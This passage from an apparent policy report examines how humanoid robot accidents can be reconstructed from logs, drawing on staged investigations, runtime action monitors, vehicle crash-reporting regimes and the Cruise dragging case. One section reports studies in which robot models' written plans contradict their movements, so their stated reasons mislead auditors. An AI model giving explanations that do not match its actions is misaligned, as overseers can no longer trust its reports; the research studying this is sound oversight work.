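| 10:42:16.20 | Measured movement | Robot takes a step; crate begins to slide |
| 10:42:16.55 | Measured movement | No load on either hand |
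| 10:42:16.60 | Safety stop | Loss of load detected; both arms stop |
| 10:42:16.60 | Remote-operator takeovers | None since the start of the shift |

The record rules out several explanations. No remote operator was steering. The hands pressed almost exactly as hard as the model had commanded, so the motors weren't at fault. The safety function worked but could not have helped, because the crate was already falling. It would have reached the floor, 90 centimetres below, about 0.4 seconds after leaving the hands.

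That leaves the choice of 62 newtons. If the friction coefficient between the hands and the crate was 0.5, the robot needed about 59 newtons on each side to hold 6 kilograms still. The jolt of a step could easily exceed this 5% margin, a risk that the confidence of 0.94 did not reflect.

An engineer can now run the saved images and instruction through both versions of the model. If version 4.2 again sets a grip force of 62 newtons and version 4.1 sets 85, that would be strong evidence that the update weakened the robot's grip. The engineer could repeat the test with images of other crates to see whether the change was general. These tests are possible only if the manufacturer has kept a copy of version 4.1.

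With the 2022 draft's default settings, the investigator would have far less information. The slide lasted 0.35 seconds and could have fallen entirely between two records. The decision field might contain a code for "carry crate", and the single meta data record might give the robot's current version, if the manufacturer had included it. The Machinery Regulation might not provide the missing information either, because its tracing log covers versions of safety software, and a manufacturer could argue that software for gripping crates has no safety function.

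Sending a hash every minute isn't enough. If the robot had sent one at 10:42:00, the next would have been due at 10:43:00, and in between someone with control of the recorder could have changed 62 newtons to 85. The recorder should therefore send its latest hash as soon as a safety stop occurs.

Even a complete record would leave some questions open. If the warehouse had switched to smoother crates that week, the operator would be partly responsible, but the images might not show the difference. Staff would have to say whether the worker was supposed to be standing there. The recorder would also have no entry for the injury, only for a lost load at 10:42:16.55, and somebody would have to match that to the broken toe in the employer's injury records.

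## Tests and case studies of what robot records reveal

Researchers have seldom tested whether investigators can work out what went wrong from a robot's records. The most direct evidence comes from RoboTIPS, a British research project that began in 2019 and staged robot accidents with volunteers. In one, which involved a crate, both the accident and the log that explained it were fictional.

### Staged accidents

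Winfield and colleagues planned these exercises in their 2020 study of accident investigation. They borrowed three questions from fields such as aviation: what happened, why it happened, and how to prevent it happening again. The pandemic then closed the laboratory, so the work described in *Role-Play as Responsible Robotics* (Webb, Dumitru and colleagues, 2021) began with online interviews. In these, volunteers imagined finding an injured neighbour beside her robot. The paper treats the recorder's data as another form of testimony, which investigators compare with what people remember.

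In April 2022 the team acted out a similar scene in Bristol with a Pepper robot. Two investigators from Oxford, who didn't know the plot, examined the robot and the room, read the recorder's data and interviewed the victim, the neighbour, a paramedic, a cleaner and the manager of the housing. Winfield's *Our first mock social robot accident and investigation* (2022) reports that the investigators correctly identified the robot's role, even though the witnesses were "not always reliable". An accident investigation expert and a robot safety expert also reached the right answer in a full run that July, according to RoboTIPS (2025).

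These successes don't show how much the recorder helped, because no second team investigated the same accident without it. The organisers had also programmed Pepper's behaviour in advance, and a planted cause is easier to find than the cause of a movement that nobody planned.

The next case, in June 2023, concerned a girl whose strong attachment to a toy robot dog caused her stress. The team staged only the investigation, for ethical and practical reasons. In the story, a software virus changed the dog's behaviour, and the investigators found the cause by combining testimony with the recorder's data.

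The best-documented exercise took place in February 2024 and involved an exoskeleton, a powered suit that helps its wearer lift things. *A Simulated real-world upper-body Exoskeleton Accident and Investigation* (Winfield, Webb and colleagues, 2024) describes a story in which two workers are injured. Paul, a warehouse worker wearing the suit, gets into a scuffle with a colleague, Mike, who falls and hurts his back. Paul then ignores his manager's advice to take a break and keeps working without a supervisor. A box falls on his face, and a colleague finds him unconscious.

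Carl Macrae, who had helped write the 2020 study, led the two-person investigation without knowing the story. The suit's recorder was designed to store 12 values a second, covering muscle activity, commands to the elbow motors, and the position, torque and temperature of each elbow.

The investigators got their main finding about Paul's accident from the recorder. Every value dropped to zero when he fell, so they concluded with high confidence that the suit had lost power. They were right, as the organisers had disconnected it. They learned the rest from witnesses, including the argument, the manager's advice and the missing supervisor. Without the witnesses, they could have recommended a safer response to power failure, but not a rule that workers must stop when a manager tells them to.

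Mike's fall was harder to explain. The log showed no movement of the suit's arms during the scuffle, which suggested that Paul might not have pushed him. But the log was missing that day's muscle readings because of a fault, so the investigators had little confidence in this evidence and couldn't rule out a push.

Even the finding about Paul was open to doubt. Winfield and colleagues call the zeros "clear and unambiguous evidence" of a power loss, but acknowledge that a row of zeros could mean that the recorder had failed. They therefore recommend a "heartbeat", a regular entry confirming that the robot is switched on and working. Here, other evidence supported a power loss, since Paul said the suit had stopped responding and the paramedic had difficulty moving his arm. Investigators won't have such accounts if a robot fails when nobody is there.

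The suit sent its data by Bluetooth to a separate laptop, which could keep running after the suit lost power. A recorder inside a humanoid robot would need its own power supply to document the same failure.

The investigators found the data hard to interpret and asked for software that could plot trends and play events back. In retrospect, they would have read the log before interviewing anyone so that they could ask better questions, but they warned that logs can be persuasive even though they record only part of what happened. The investigators had 12 values a second to interpret, while full-speed data from a humanoid robot with 30 joints could reach 90,000 values a second.

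### Checking actions as they happen

Some researchers want software to check a robot's actions while it works. The software may prevent accidents, and it also records which actions it allowed or refused.

In *Harnessing Embodied Agents*, Qin, Luan and colleagues (2026) put a separate layer of software between the part of a robot that plans and the part that acts. This layer checks each proposed action against written rules, monitors the action while the robot carries it out, and can stop it, attempt a recovery or let a person take over. An auditor could read the rules without understanding the learned model.

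The framework was tested only in simulation, over 1,000 randomised trials. It intercepted 96.2% of unauthorised actions. When conditions deteriorated during a task, it reduced the share of cases in which the robot continued unsafely from 100% to 22.2%. It also detected 61.3% of violations during execution, while the five methods used for comparison detected none.

Even with these improvements, nearly four in ten violations during execution went undetected. If the layer misses a violation, its log will show an approved action and no sign of a problem. The log may also show which rule permitted an action, but it doesn't show why the model proposed it.

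*EmbodiedGovBench*, by the same group (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026), proposes seven things to test, including whether a robot uses functions it isn't authorised to use, whether it still works safely after an update and how quickly a person can override it. Its measure of "audit completeness" tests whether a robot leaves enough of a record to show what happened, why and on whose authority. That record would include who requested an action, who carried it out, which rule the system checked and whether a person intervened.

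This work mainly proposes measures. Qin and colleagues list their contributions as test scenarios, metrics and an initial protocol for comparing single robots and fleets, and they list no results from physical robots. Several of the measures match the functions of their own framework, so the benchmark would be more convincing if other groups used it on other systems.

The completeness of a robot's records would be hard to score. Suppose an auditor expects ten entries about an accident and finds nine. The record would score 90%, but the missing entry could be the remote operator's command that caused the injury. A regulator would do better to make a few entries compulsory than to rely on an overall score.

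In *RegHarness*, Liu, Gao and colleagues (2026) studied software agents that write programs for a simulated robot arm. The "regulating" in their subtitle refers to controlling which pieces of code the agents keep, not legal oversight. Their system tries each step from a reset scene and keeps it only if an automatic verifier passes it and a language model acting as auditor approves. The system succeeded in 158 of 180 trials (60 tasks, each from three starting arrangements), compared with 71 for the system they started from. The method depends on resetting the scene after a mistake, so they confined it to simulation.

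An auditor can learn more from the failures than from the success rate. In 117 of the original system's 670 failed runs, or about 17%, the verifier flagged no failed step, so anyone who read only its verdicts would have missed the failure. In one trial of the new system, the arm was supposed to move a can of tomato sauce but moved a bottle instead. The software approved all eight steps of the plan, each of which had met its own goal, and only a check of the whole task revealed the error.

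Between runs, a coding agent read the full logs and camera frames of failed trials, looked for the first step that went wrong and proposed changes to the arm's reusable skills. With the revised skills, the original system succeeded in 135 trials instead of 71. This is good evidence that detailed records help to diagnose faults, although the coding agent could also read the simulator's success checks, which have no equivalent after a real accident.

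### Safeguards in care systems

Developers of care technology often don't describe its safeguards. Ragusa, Guiducci and Cavallo (2027), in *From AI-Enabled Remote Patient Monitoring Toward Agentic Robotics*, reviewed 93 systems from papers published between 2018 and 2026. In 24 of them (25.8%), they found no identifiable governance mechanism or too little information to tell. They defined governance as arrangements such as human oversight, the ability to override the system, audit records and safety limits, and didn't count data protection alone.

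The gap was largest among systems that only analyse data, raise alerts or make recommendations.

| What the system does | Systems | No identifiable mechanism, or too little information |
|---|---|---|
| Analyses, alerts or recommends | 67 | 20 (29.9%) |
| Prepares or triggers an action under human authorisation or supervision | 14 | 1 (7.1%) |
| Acts without immediate human confirmation | 8 | 2 (25.0%) |

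The other four systems only collected or passed on data, or made predictions without supporting a decision.

Ragusa and colleagues describe this as a gap in reporting, not proof that safeguards were absent. That is fair, since a paper about a prototype may leave out a stop button that the laboratory used. But a system could count as governed because a person approved its actions, even if it kept no log, so the share without a usable audit trail may be higher than 25.8%.

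The review contains little about humanoid robots in particular. Only 16 of the 93 systems had a physical robot body, and none had reached sustained use in care. Seven systems could prepare or take action and had been through trials with real users, and all seven had at least one reported safeguard. Ragusa and colleagues suggest that ethics reviews and user testing may have encouraged better documentation. If so, a regulator could expect compulsory reporting to have a similar effect.

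### Whether a robot's written reasons explain its actions

Some vision-language-action models write a few sentences before they move, describing the scene and the planned next action. The written plan can differ from the physical outcome of the model's actions, a mismatch that *Do What You Say* (2025) calls the "Embodied Chain-of-Thought Faithfulness Gap". An auditor who wants these sentences in the log to explain the robot's behavior therefore can't assume that they match what it did.

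*When Reasoning Helps Action* (Karnik, Lee and colleagues, 2026) measured the gap between written plans and movements in DeepThinkVLA, a model that controls a simulated robot arm. The model writes a new passage before every ten movement commands, and 81% of these passages included a plan to grasp or release something. Karnik and colleagues checked whether the gripper's fingers then moved more than 2 millimetres in the planned direction. They repeated the test while a second model steered the text towards accurate statements.

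| What the gripper did next | With the model's own text | With steered text |
|---|---|---|
| Moved as stated | 9.0% | 14.0% |
| Moved the opposite way | 14.9% | 10.4% |
| Made no detectable movement | 76.1% | 75.6% |

Many of the cases without movement may be harmless, since the model could have written "grasp" while the arm was still approaching the object. The contradictions are harder to excuse, because when the model wrote that it would release something, the gripper closed in 23.7% of cases and opened in 8.7%. A log containing only the text would have misled an investigator about both what the hand did and why.

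More accurate statements didn't improve the arm's performance either. Steering raised the accuracy of the model's statements about whether it was holding an object from 69.3% to 90.2%, as judged by another AI model. But the arm's success rate over 1,509 attempts hardly changed, from 78.9% to 78.3%.

Karnik and colleagues also replaced the text before the model chose its movements, using the same 100 trials each time. The arm succeeded in 86 trials with its original text, 89 with correct text, 90 with gibberish and 91 with no text. None of these differences was statistically significant. The replacements changed the gripper's commands in roughly a fifth to a quarter of cases, so the text did affect the movements, but not reliably in the way its meaning would suggest.

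Written reasoning does matter in some cases. *Altered Thoughts, Altered Actions* (Trinh, Azam and colleagues, 2026) tested the same model on ten simulated tasks in which only language specified the goal. Correct reasoning recovered 47.8 percentage points of the success lost to a wrong instruction. The text may therefore be better evidence of which object the robot was pursuing than of what its hand was about to do.

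The link between written reasons and actions also varies between models. In Karnik and colleagues' simulated tests of Alpamayo 1.5, a driving model, steering the text towards accurate statements led the car to brake more. On 300 difficult drives, the collision rate fell from 15.3% to 10.7%. An auditor would need test results for the specific model in a robot, and probably for the specific version, before giving its written reasons much weight.

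Even text that fits the action perfectly may not explain it. Foutter, Cercola and colleagues (2026), in *Do Vision-Language-Action Models Mean What They Say?*, distinguish reasoning that improves a model's performance from reasoning that reflects how the model actually reached its decision. They divide a driving model's output into a description of the scene, a justification, a chosen manoeuvre and a path, and then check five links:

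F = R(scene, description) × R(description, justification) × R(justification, manoeuvre) × R(manoeuvre, path) × R(justification, path)

Each R is 1 if the two parts are consistent and 0 if they aren't, so a single inconsistency makes F equal to 0. Foutter and colleagues prove that, with perfect checks, a model whose reasoning determines its actions will always score 1. But a model can also score 1 when its reasoning doesn't determine its actions. For example, a humanoid robot that sees a child, writes "there is a child ahead, so I will stop" and stops would score 1 on an equivalent test, even if it stopped because it had reached the end of its route.

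Foutter and colleagues also asked an annotator to compare the text an Alpamayo model produced on 200 samples before and after a further round of training. The later version often predicted better paths even when its reasoning was no better or had become worse. This is a small study of driving, and they call the connection between reasoning and predicted paths inconclusive. Still, it suggests that a manufacturer could improve a robot's behaviour through an update without making its explanations more truthful.

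Timing can further weaken the connection between a robot's written reasoning and its actions. In *Fast ECoT* (2025), a robot model was made to act after each successive step of its reasoning. If stopping early produced almost the same action as the full text, the remaining steps had probably contributed little. Reasoning was generally less faithful when the model generated it separately from its actions, probably because the text lagged behind events. A recorder should therefore store when the model wrote each passage as well as when the robot moved.

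Changing the model's inputs, such as by removing a bystander from a saved image, gives better evidence of what caused an action. *Embodied Interpretability* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) hides parts of the camera image and measures how the predicted action changes. It reports that this method explains actions more faithfully than existing methods across a range of manipulation tasks.

An auditor can use a robot's written reasoning as a lead. If the robot wrote that the path was clear when its camera image showed a child, it may have failed to detect the child, which an engineer can test by running the model again. If it wrote that it would stop and then kicked, the auditor should investigate the mismatch whether or not the text influenced the movement. But the auditor shouldn't close an inquiry just because the robot gave a sensible explanation and its movement matched.

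### What became public after real incidents

Public records are incomplete even for older kinds of robot. In a 2020 study, Winfield and colleagues searched OSHA's accident records since 1984 for the word "robot" and found 43 accidents, 29 of them fatal. Another American agency had counted 61 robot-related deaths, more than twice as many, between 1992 and 2015 alone.

Winfield and colleagues also cite a Finnish study of 25 severe accidents involving robots or similar machines between 1989 and 2006. Only about 20% happened while the machine was running automatically without a disturbance, and many happened during troubleshooting. A recorder that switches off when a technician opens a panel or selects a maintenance mode could therefore miss many severe accidents.

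Records on surgical robots are better because researchers could compare the number of incidents with the number of procedures. The US Food and Drug Administration collected 10,624 reports between 2000 and 2013, including 1,391 injuries and 144 deaths. Surgeons performed more than 1.75 million robotic procedures in that period, so there were about eight reported deaths per 100,000 procedures. A report doesn't establish that the robot caused the death, but a regulator can at least compare the rate from year to year.

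Robots in public places have no comparable record. In 2016 a security robot made by the American firm Knightscope collided with a toddler in a Californian shopping centre. The family said it had knocked the boy down and run over his foot. Knightscope said the robot had swerved to avoid him and its sensors had registered no vibration alert. The firm was relying on its own log, and the missing alert could equally have meant that the sensors were not sensitive enough to detect a small child.

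Most known incidents with humanoid robots came to light through videos. In December 2025, a Tesla Optimus robot at an event in Miami knocked over water bottles, raised its hands to its head and fell backwards. Many viewers thought a remote operator had just taken off a headset. The gesture makes this plausible, but only a record of who was controlling the robot could confirm or rule it out.

A 2025 video shows a Unitree H1 thrashing while hanging from a support. Its owner, the founder of a robot-fighting company, said the team had run a whole-body control policy while the robot's feet were off the ground. This explanation is plausible, because a balance controller may make larger and larger corrections if its movements don't have the expected effect. To confirm it, an outsider would need the foot-sensor readings, the policy version and the joint commands.

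Former employees may be another source of information about incidents. In November 2025 Robert Gruendel, Figure's former head of product safety, sued the company, alleging that it had dismissed him for raising concerns. He claimed that its robots were powerful enough to fracture a human skull, and that one had malfunctioned and cut a quarter-inch gash in a steel refrigerator door. Figure denied the allegations and said it had dismissed him for poor performance. Nobody was hurt in the alleged malfunction, and a regulator might never hear about a near miss like this without a lawsuit.

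Public reports of the robot that kicked a child do not establish the cause either. Video clips can also make a rare fault look common, because people are more likely to share videos of robots falling over than of robots standing still.

### Data sent by the Unitree G1

In September 2025, the security researchers Víctor Mayoral-Vilches, Andreas Makris and Kevin Finisterre published a study of the Unitree G1, a humanoid robot. They found that it sent data about its sensors and the state of its software to two outside servers every five minutes without notifying the operator. They said the servers were in China.

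In a companion report, Mayoral-Vilches listed audio, visual, spatial and joint data among the information the robot's connections carried. The researchers argued that the transfers breached the EU's data protection law, which requires firms to have a legal basis for processing personal data and to tell people about it. They studied one model, the G1, with the software of the time, so their study can't show what other humanoid robots send or what the G1 sends after later updates.

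A robot that sends a message every 300 seconds sends 192 in a 16-hour day. That could be enough to track its battery, temperature and software faults, and perhaps its hours of use. It would be far too infrequent to reconstruct a kick, unless the robot also sent a detailed record when something happened.

The G1 study also shows that a robot can produce data without keeping a visible log. The useful questions for a manufacturer are what data leaves the robot, how often, where it goes and how long the recipient keeps it. An auditor can check some of the answers by monitoring the robot's network traffic, as the researchers did. Even if encryption hides the contents, the destination, timing and volume of the messages can reveal a transfer that the manufacturer didn't mention.

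## What regulators learned from vehicles that report data

No regulator has long experience with humanoid fleets, but several have received data from vehicles for years. The four arrangements below collect very different amounts of data.

| Arrangement | What firms or vehicles record or send | When | Who receives it | What the public sees |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| US Standing General Order | A form describing each qualifying crash | Within five days or the next month | Federal road safety agency | Monthly files, partly redacted |
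| UN rules for automated driving | Changes of control and faults, stored in the vehicle; reports on performance in service | Recorder read after an event; reports after deployment | Investigators; vehicle approval authorities | No routine release of recorder data |
| China's GB/T 32960 | Speed, position, battery, motor and alarm data | At least every 30 seconds | Manufacturer, then government platforms | Summary statistics |
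| Mobility Data Specification | Scooter locations, status and trips | Live or later, depending on the city | City transport department | Varies by city |

### American crash reports

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA) has required crash reports from makers and operators of automated vehicles since 2021. Its current rules, the *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025. They cover automated driving systems, which do all the driving in at least some conditions, and "Level 2" driver assistance, which steers and controls speed while a person supervises.

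A crash on a public road can qualify if the system was engaged at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until its end, even if the driver took control just before impact. The company has five days to report a crash after learning that someone died or went to hospital, that a vehicle hit a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user, or that an airbag opened. For automated driving systems, the five-day deadline also applies if a vehicle was towed away. The company reports less serious crashes of vehicles with these systems monthly if the damage probably exceeds $1,000, or if the automated vehicle hit something or was the only vehicle involved.

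The company's reporting deadline starts when it receives notice from any source, including a news story or an unverified complaint. It must later correct any important details it got wrong, such as the injury or whether the system was engaged. It can be fined up to $27,874 per violation per day for late, incomplete or untruthful reports.

An earlier version of the order gave companies one day to report the worst crashes. NHTSA's *Information Collection Request Supporting Statements* explains that this kept their staff on call at weekends, while the agency often didn't follow up for several days. A very short deadline helps only if someone at the regulator is ready to act on the report.

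NHTSA's crash report form covers the vehicle, the road, the injuries and the vehicle's movement before the crash, and includes a written account. It doesn't require the sensor log. NHTSA publishes the reports each month without the exact date or the end of the vehicle's identification number. Companies can ask the agency to withhold the name of the software version, whether the vehicle was within its intended operating conditions, and the written account. Outsiders would particularly want these three fields when trying to explain a crash. Hill and Parkinson (2026), in *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes*, also question how much the public can learn from the redacted records.

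In May 2026 the order named 106 companies. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) estimates that they will file 9,574 reports a year, made up of 5,425 first reports about automated driving systems, 3,704 about Level 2 systems and 445 updates. At two hours each, the reports cost about $250 apiece in labour.

### Faults in the crash data

Reports can outnumber crashes because the same crash may be reported more than once. *Where ADS Crashes Differ* (Jang, 2026) reduced 3,773 filings on automated driving systems to 2,668 distinct incidents on public roads. Of the filings removed, 437 were older versions of the same report and 363 were further reports of a crash already in the file. The rest covered crashes in car parks or crashes where the system was not confirmed to be engaged. *Not All Synthetic Data Are Equal* (2026) also had to rebuild its list of crashes from the reports.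 Since June 2025, only one company generally has to report each crash, unless another company has materially different information.

Companies also interpret the form differently. Jang found that, of two robotaxi companies, Waymo entered "None" as the operator of a driverless car, while Cruise entered a remote operator. For crashes from 2021 to 2024, counting only the reports that list "None" gives 456 driverless incidents, all but one of them Waymo's. Including reports that list a remote operator gives 576.

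Tow-aways are a misleading measure of severity. In 791 crashes only the automated vehicle needed a tow, while in 159 the other vehicle did. Jang attributes the difference to fleet operators recovering any vehicle that can't resume driving by itself, even one with little damage. A humanoid robot's "removal from service" could mislead a regulator in the same way.

The written accounts are incomplete too. For 512 crashes, the company named a police agency elsewhere on the form, but 237 of the accounts didn't mention the police. Fixed fields are therefore safer for facts that a regulator wants to count.

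Detecting crashes is even harder. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* warns that a manufacturer whose cars transmit detailed data may report more crashes than one that relies on customers to call, which can make the more open or better-equipped company look more dangerous. Automatic detection can also fail. In 2025 NHTSA found that Tesla had reported some crashes several months late, and it began questioning the company with *Information Request ID AQ25002-01* (2025). Tesla blamed a fault in its data collection, which it said it had fixed, according to Claims Journal (2025).

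The order also doesn't require companies to report how many vehicles they run or how far those vehicles travel. *Credibility-Weighted Pricing of Autonomous Vehicle Liability Under Operational Design Domain Shift* (2026), a study of insurance pricing, counted 648 Waymo crashes in four cities between June 2025 and April 2026. It had to estimate the mileage, about 116 million miles, from Waymo's public announcements.

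The study's crash counts and estimated mileage give rates of 2.9 crashes per million miles in Phoenix and 10.2 in Austin. But the study estimated each city's mileage from its share of all Waymo's driving up to December 2025. If Austin's service was newer and growing faster, its true mileage in this period was higher than the estimate and its crash rate was lower. The difference between the cities could therefore come partly from the missing mileage data.

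Several organisations asked NHTSA to fill these gaps when it renewed the programme in 2026. NHTSA declined to require mileage or reports of near misses, saying the programme was meant to give early warning of defects, not to compare companies. It can still demand mileage during an investigation.

Crash reports can give regulators early warning of a pattern even without crash rates. In May 2026 NHTSA opened an investigation into Avride's automated cars after identifying 16 crashes, many involving unsafe lane changes or a failure to slow for other vehicles. In August Avride recalled the software on 223 vehicles, according to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened preliminary evaluation PE26003 into Avride's automated driving system* (2026). Avride said its incidents per mile had fallen, but the public crash reports aren't enough to confirm that.

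Crash reports are less useful for detecting dangerous behaviour that hasn't yet hurt anyone. Waymo's cars drove past stopped school buses with flashing red lights, but Waymo's recall filing reported no collisions. According to The Machine Record's *NHTSA opened a recall query* (2026), most of the reported incidents happened after Waymo said it had fully deployed its software fix. A regulator that counted only crashes would have missed both the problem and the apparent failure of the fix.

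### Recorders under UN rules

UN Regulation 157, in force since 2021, covers systems that keep a car in its lane and control its speed without constant supervision. The car must have a "data storage system for automated driving", which records whether the driver or the system was in control.

The recorder makes an entry when the system switches on or off, asks the driver to take over, begins an emergency manoeuvre, suffers a severe failure or detects a collision. Each entry gives the type of event, the reason where relevant, the date, and the time to within a second. If several events share a timestamp, the recorder must preserve their order. It must hold at least 2,500 entries, which the regulation treats as about six months of use, and may overwrite the oldest once it is full. The data must survive a serious crash, and investigators must be able to retrieve it even if the car has lost its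 main power.

These entries would settle one of the most common disputes about humanoid robots, which is whether a remote operator was in control. They would not explain why a robot moved as it did, because Regulation 157 doesn't require the recorder to keep camera images or the path the system chose. A separate event data recorder, covered by Regulation 160, stores speed, braking and similar readings for about five seconds before a crash. Neither recorder has to send its data to a regulator, and national law determines who may read it.

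On 24 June 2026 the UN's vehicle regulation forum adopted a broader regulation on automated driving systems, including fully driverless ones, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). GlobalAutoRegs (2026) lists it under the provisional number 185 and says it covers cars, buses, lorries and some lighter vehicles. ERTICO expected it to enter into force in late July (*UNECE adopts first ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles*, 2026). GlobalAutoRegs' *ADS* (2026) describes a parallel global technical regulation with similar duties, which the forum also considered.

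The manufacturer must have an audited safety management system and present a safety case, a documented argument that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk. After the vehicles go on sale, it must monitor them and report on their performance, according to UN News (2026). Vehicles also need data recorders, according to S&P Global. Authorities can use the in-service reports to check the safety case against how the vehicles perform in use, which a test before approval cannot show.

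Much depends on data storage and how in-service monitoring will work in practice, which were both still among the working group's remaining tasks in May 2026, shortly before the vote, according to GlobalAutoRegs. The arrangement also relies on the manufacturer to collect and analyse the evidence about its own vehicles. If the manufacturer overlooks an event, the authority may have no independent way to find it.

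### Continuous data from China's electric vehicles

Vehicles in China's system send data even when nothing has gone wrong. Since 2017 the Chinese government has required manufacturers to connect new electric, plug-in hybrid and fuel-cell vehicles to a monitoring system. GB/T 32960, a national standard published in 2016, specifies what data the vehicles send and in what format.

A terminal in the vehicle sends data to the manufacturer's platform, which forwards it to government platforms. The national platform is at the Beijing Institute of Technology. In the 2016 edition, the main fields are:

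| Group | Examples of data |
|---|---|
| Vehicle | Running and charging status, speed, total mileage, gear |
| Battery | Charge, voltage, current, insulation resistance, cell voltages and temperatures |
| Motor | Status, speed, torque and temperature |
| Location | Longitude and latitude |
| Alarms | Severity and type, such as an overheating battery or a brake fault |

The vehicle must report data at least once every 30 seconds. For a level 3 alarm, meaning a fault so serious that the driver should stop immediately or call for help, it must also supply data from 30 seconds before the fault to 30 seconds after it, recorded at least once per second. Because the terminal sends the earlier data after the fault, it has to store recent readings at a higher rate than it normally transmits them.

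More than 6.6 million vehicles had connected to China's national platform by the end of 2021. The total should now be several times higher, because the country had about 31 million of these vehicles on its roads by the end of 2024. A car driven for two hours sends at least 240 routine messages.

Because the feed includes total mileage, officials can compare battery alarms with the distance each model has travelled, which NHTSA can't do with its crash reports. Officials can also look for a rising temperature or an uneven cell voltage before a fire, without waiting for an owner to complain.

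The feed is much less useful for judging how a car drives, because it has no camera images or record of an automated driving system's decisions. If a car narrowly missed a child between two routine messages, without any battery or motor fault, the feed would not show it. Sending the same fields more often would not solve this, because none of them describes people near the car.

Continuous reporting also gives the authorities a detailed record of private movements. The Associated Press reported in 2018 that more than 200 manufacturers were sending location and other data to government-backed centres, and that many drivers didn't know about it. A regulator could look for battery faults using location data that is much less precise.

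### Scooters and privacy in Los Angeles

When American cities asked for location data, privacy became the main point of dispute. The Los Angeles transport department created the Mobility Data Specification in 2018 to manage rental scooters and bicycles, and other cities later adopted it. The non-profit Open Mobility Foundation now maintains it.

One part of the specification lets a city collect past trips and status changes from an operator's server. Another has the operator send events to the city as they happen. The data includes a vehicle's identity and type, whether it is available, in use or out of service, and the times and route of each trip. Cities can use it to find badly parked scooters or check whether an operator serves poorer districts. A third part lets the city publish rules, such as speed limits and no-parking areas, in a form that operators' software can read.

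The specification doesn't require riders' names, but trip data can still identify someone. A regular journey from one house to a particular clinic might reveal who made it and why. In 2019 Uber's scooter business, Jump, refused to give Los Angeles live data, and the city suspended its permit. Uber lost an administrative appeal and sued, but dropped the case after transferring Jump to another company, Lime, in 2020.

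Two civil liberties groups, the ACLU and the Electronic Frontier Foundation, then helped riders sue the city. A federal court dismissed the case, and an appeals court upheld the dismissal in May 2022, so Los Angeles could keep its requirement. The appeals court held that riders had voluntarily given their locations to the scooter companies, and that the city's collection of the data was therefore not a search under the US Constitution.

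The ruling settled only whether the city could collect the routes. To count scooters in each district, the city needs much less than every rider's path. A later version of the specification added reports that give monthly trip totals by area and hide any count below ten. A similar report could give a regulator the total hours robots worked in each type of building without showing what happened in a particular home.

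### The Cruise accident

On 2 October 2023, a human-driven car hit a woman crossing a street in San Francisco and threw her into the path of a Cruise robotaxi. The robotaxi, which had nobody on board, braked but still hit her, then stopped. It then tried to pull over, dragging her about 20 feet (6 metres) beneath it at up to 7.7 miles per hour. She survived with serious injuries.

Investigators could explain the car's behaviour unusually well from its records. Cruise, which belonged to General Motors, hired the law firm Quinn Emanuel to investigate, and published the firm's report in January 2024 with a technical analysis by the engineering firm Exponent. Exponent found that the software had misclassified the collision as a side impact, so the car pulled over instead of staying where it was. One camera showed the woman's legs throughout, and the software briefly detected them but didn't identify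 them as part of a person. The car finally stopped because it registered a fault at one wheel.

Cruise received a short video within minutes, but it ended before the dragging. Cruise staff had access to a 45-second video of the whole accident early the next morning. Quinn Emanuel found that more than 100 employees knew about the dragging before Cruise met California's Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) later that day.

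Cruise's representatives also met NHTSA and city officials on 3 October. They planned to play the full video without commentary, but according to Quinn Emanuel, internet problems probably prevented some officials from seeing it clearly or completely. The representatives didn't tell the officials about the dragging. The DMV said it had seen only the footage up to the first stop. It learned about the dragging from another agency and received the full video on 13 October.

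Cruise's first written report to NHTSA under the Standing General Order and its follow-up report both described the collision but left out the dragging. Anyone relying on these reports would have concluded that the robotaxi braked and stopped after another driver caused the accident.

The DMV suspended Cruise's driverless permits on 24 October, and in November Cruise recalled the software on 950 cars. California's utilities commission later fined Cruise $112,500, and NHTSA fined it $1.5 million. In November 2024 Cruise admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay a $500,000 criminal fine under a deferred prosecution agreement. The three penalties totaled about $2.1 million, which probably mattered less to the company than the permit suspension. General Motors stopped funding the robotaxi business in December 2024.

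Quinn Emanuel blamed poor leadership and an adversarial attitude towards regulators, but did not find that staff had planned to deceive officials at the meetings. The data existed and many employees had seen it, but regulators depended on the company to describe it or show it to them, so a better recorder would not have fixed the problem.

NHTSA's settlement with Cruise required the company to report its number of vehicles and the miles they travelled. The agency has not extended this requirement to every company. In 2026 it also rejected suggestions to require independent verification of crash reports, including by tamper-evident ledgers. NHTSA said that verification would make the reports slower and more expensive, and that it already checks police reports, news stories and complaints. The delay is a good reason not to verify a first report. But a company could send a quick summary and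 then the original recording, and a regulator could compare the two without delaying either.

### California's reports of human takeovers

California tried to learn from events less serious than crashes. Companies testing automated cars on its public roads had to report each year how many miles the cars drove and how often the automated mode disengaged, either because the technology failed or because the test driver needed to take over for safety. Journalists and companies often divided the mileage by these "disengagements" to rank the cars.

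The results could change implausibly fast. The Chinese company Baidu reported about 206 miles per disengagement for 2018 and 18,050 for 2019, ahead of Waymo's 13,219. But Baidu's 2019 figure came from six disengagements in about 108,000 miles, while Waymo's came from 110 in 1.45 million miles, so the ranking was weak evidence of which company's cars were safer.

A company can improve its takeover rate by choosing easier roads or by telling test drivers to wait longer before taking over. Suppose a cautious driver takes over ten times in 10,000 miles, and nine of those takeovers prove unnecessary. A bolder driver might take over only once, giving the same software a score ten times better while exposing other road users to more risk.

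Lin, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *When Compliance Data Masquerades as Evaluation*, note that the California DMV never intended the reports to compare companies. The reports left out simulation, private roads and testing in other states, and different rules applied once a company moved from testing to deployment. The reports also gave little explanation. *SAVeD* (2025), a paper describing a collection of crash and near-miss videos, notes that California's reports usually contain brief accounts based on what human drivers said. According to Lin and colleagues, California has since adopted rules that require more safety information.

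Counts of remote takeovers of humanoid robots could mislead in the same way. A firm that tells its operators to step in whenever a child approaches should not look worse than one that lets the robot continue. If a regulator published only the total, firms would have a reason to discourage takeovers. Takeovers are still worth recording, because an investigator can look at what the robot was about to do.

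### What carries over to humanoid robots

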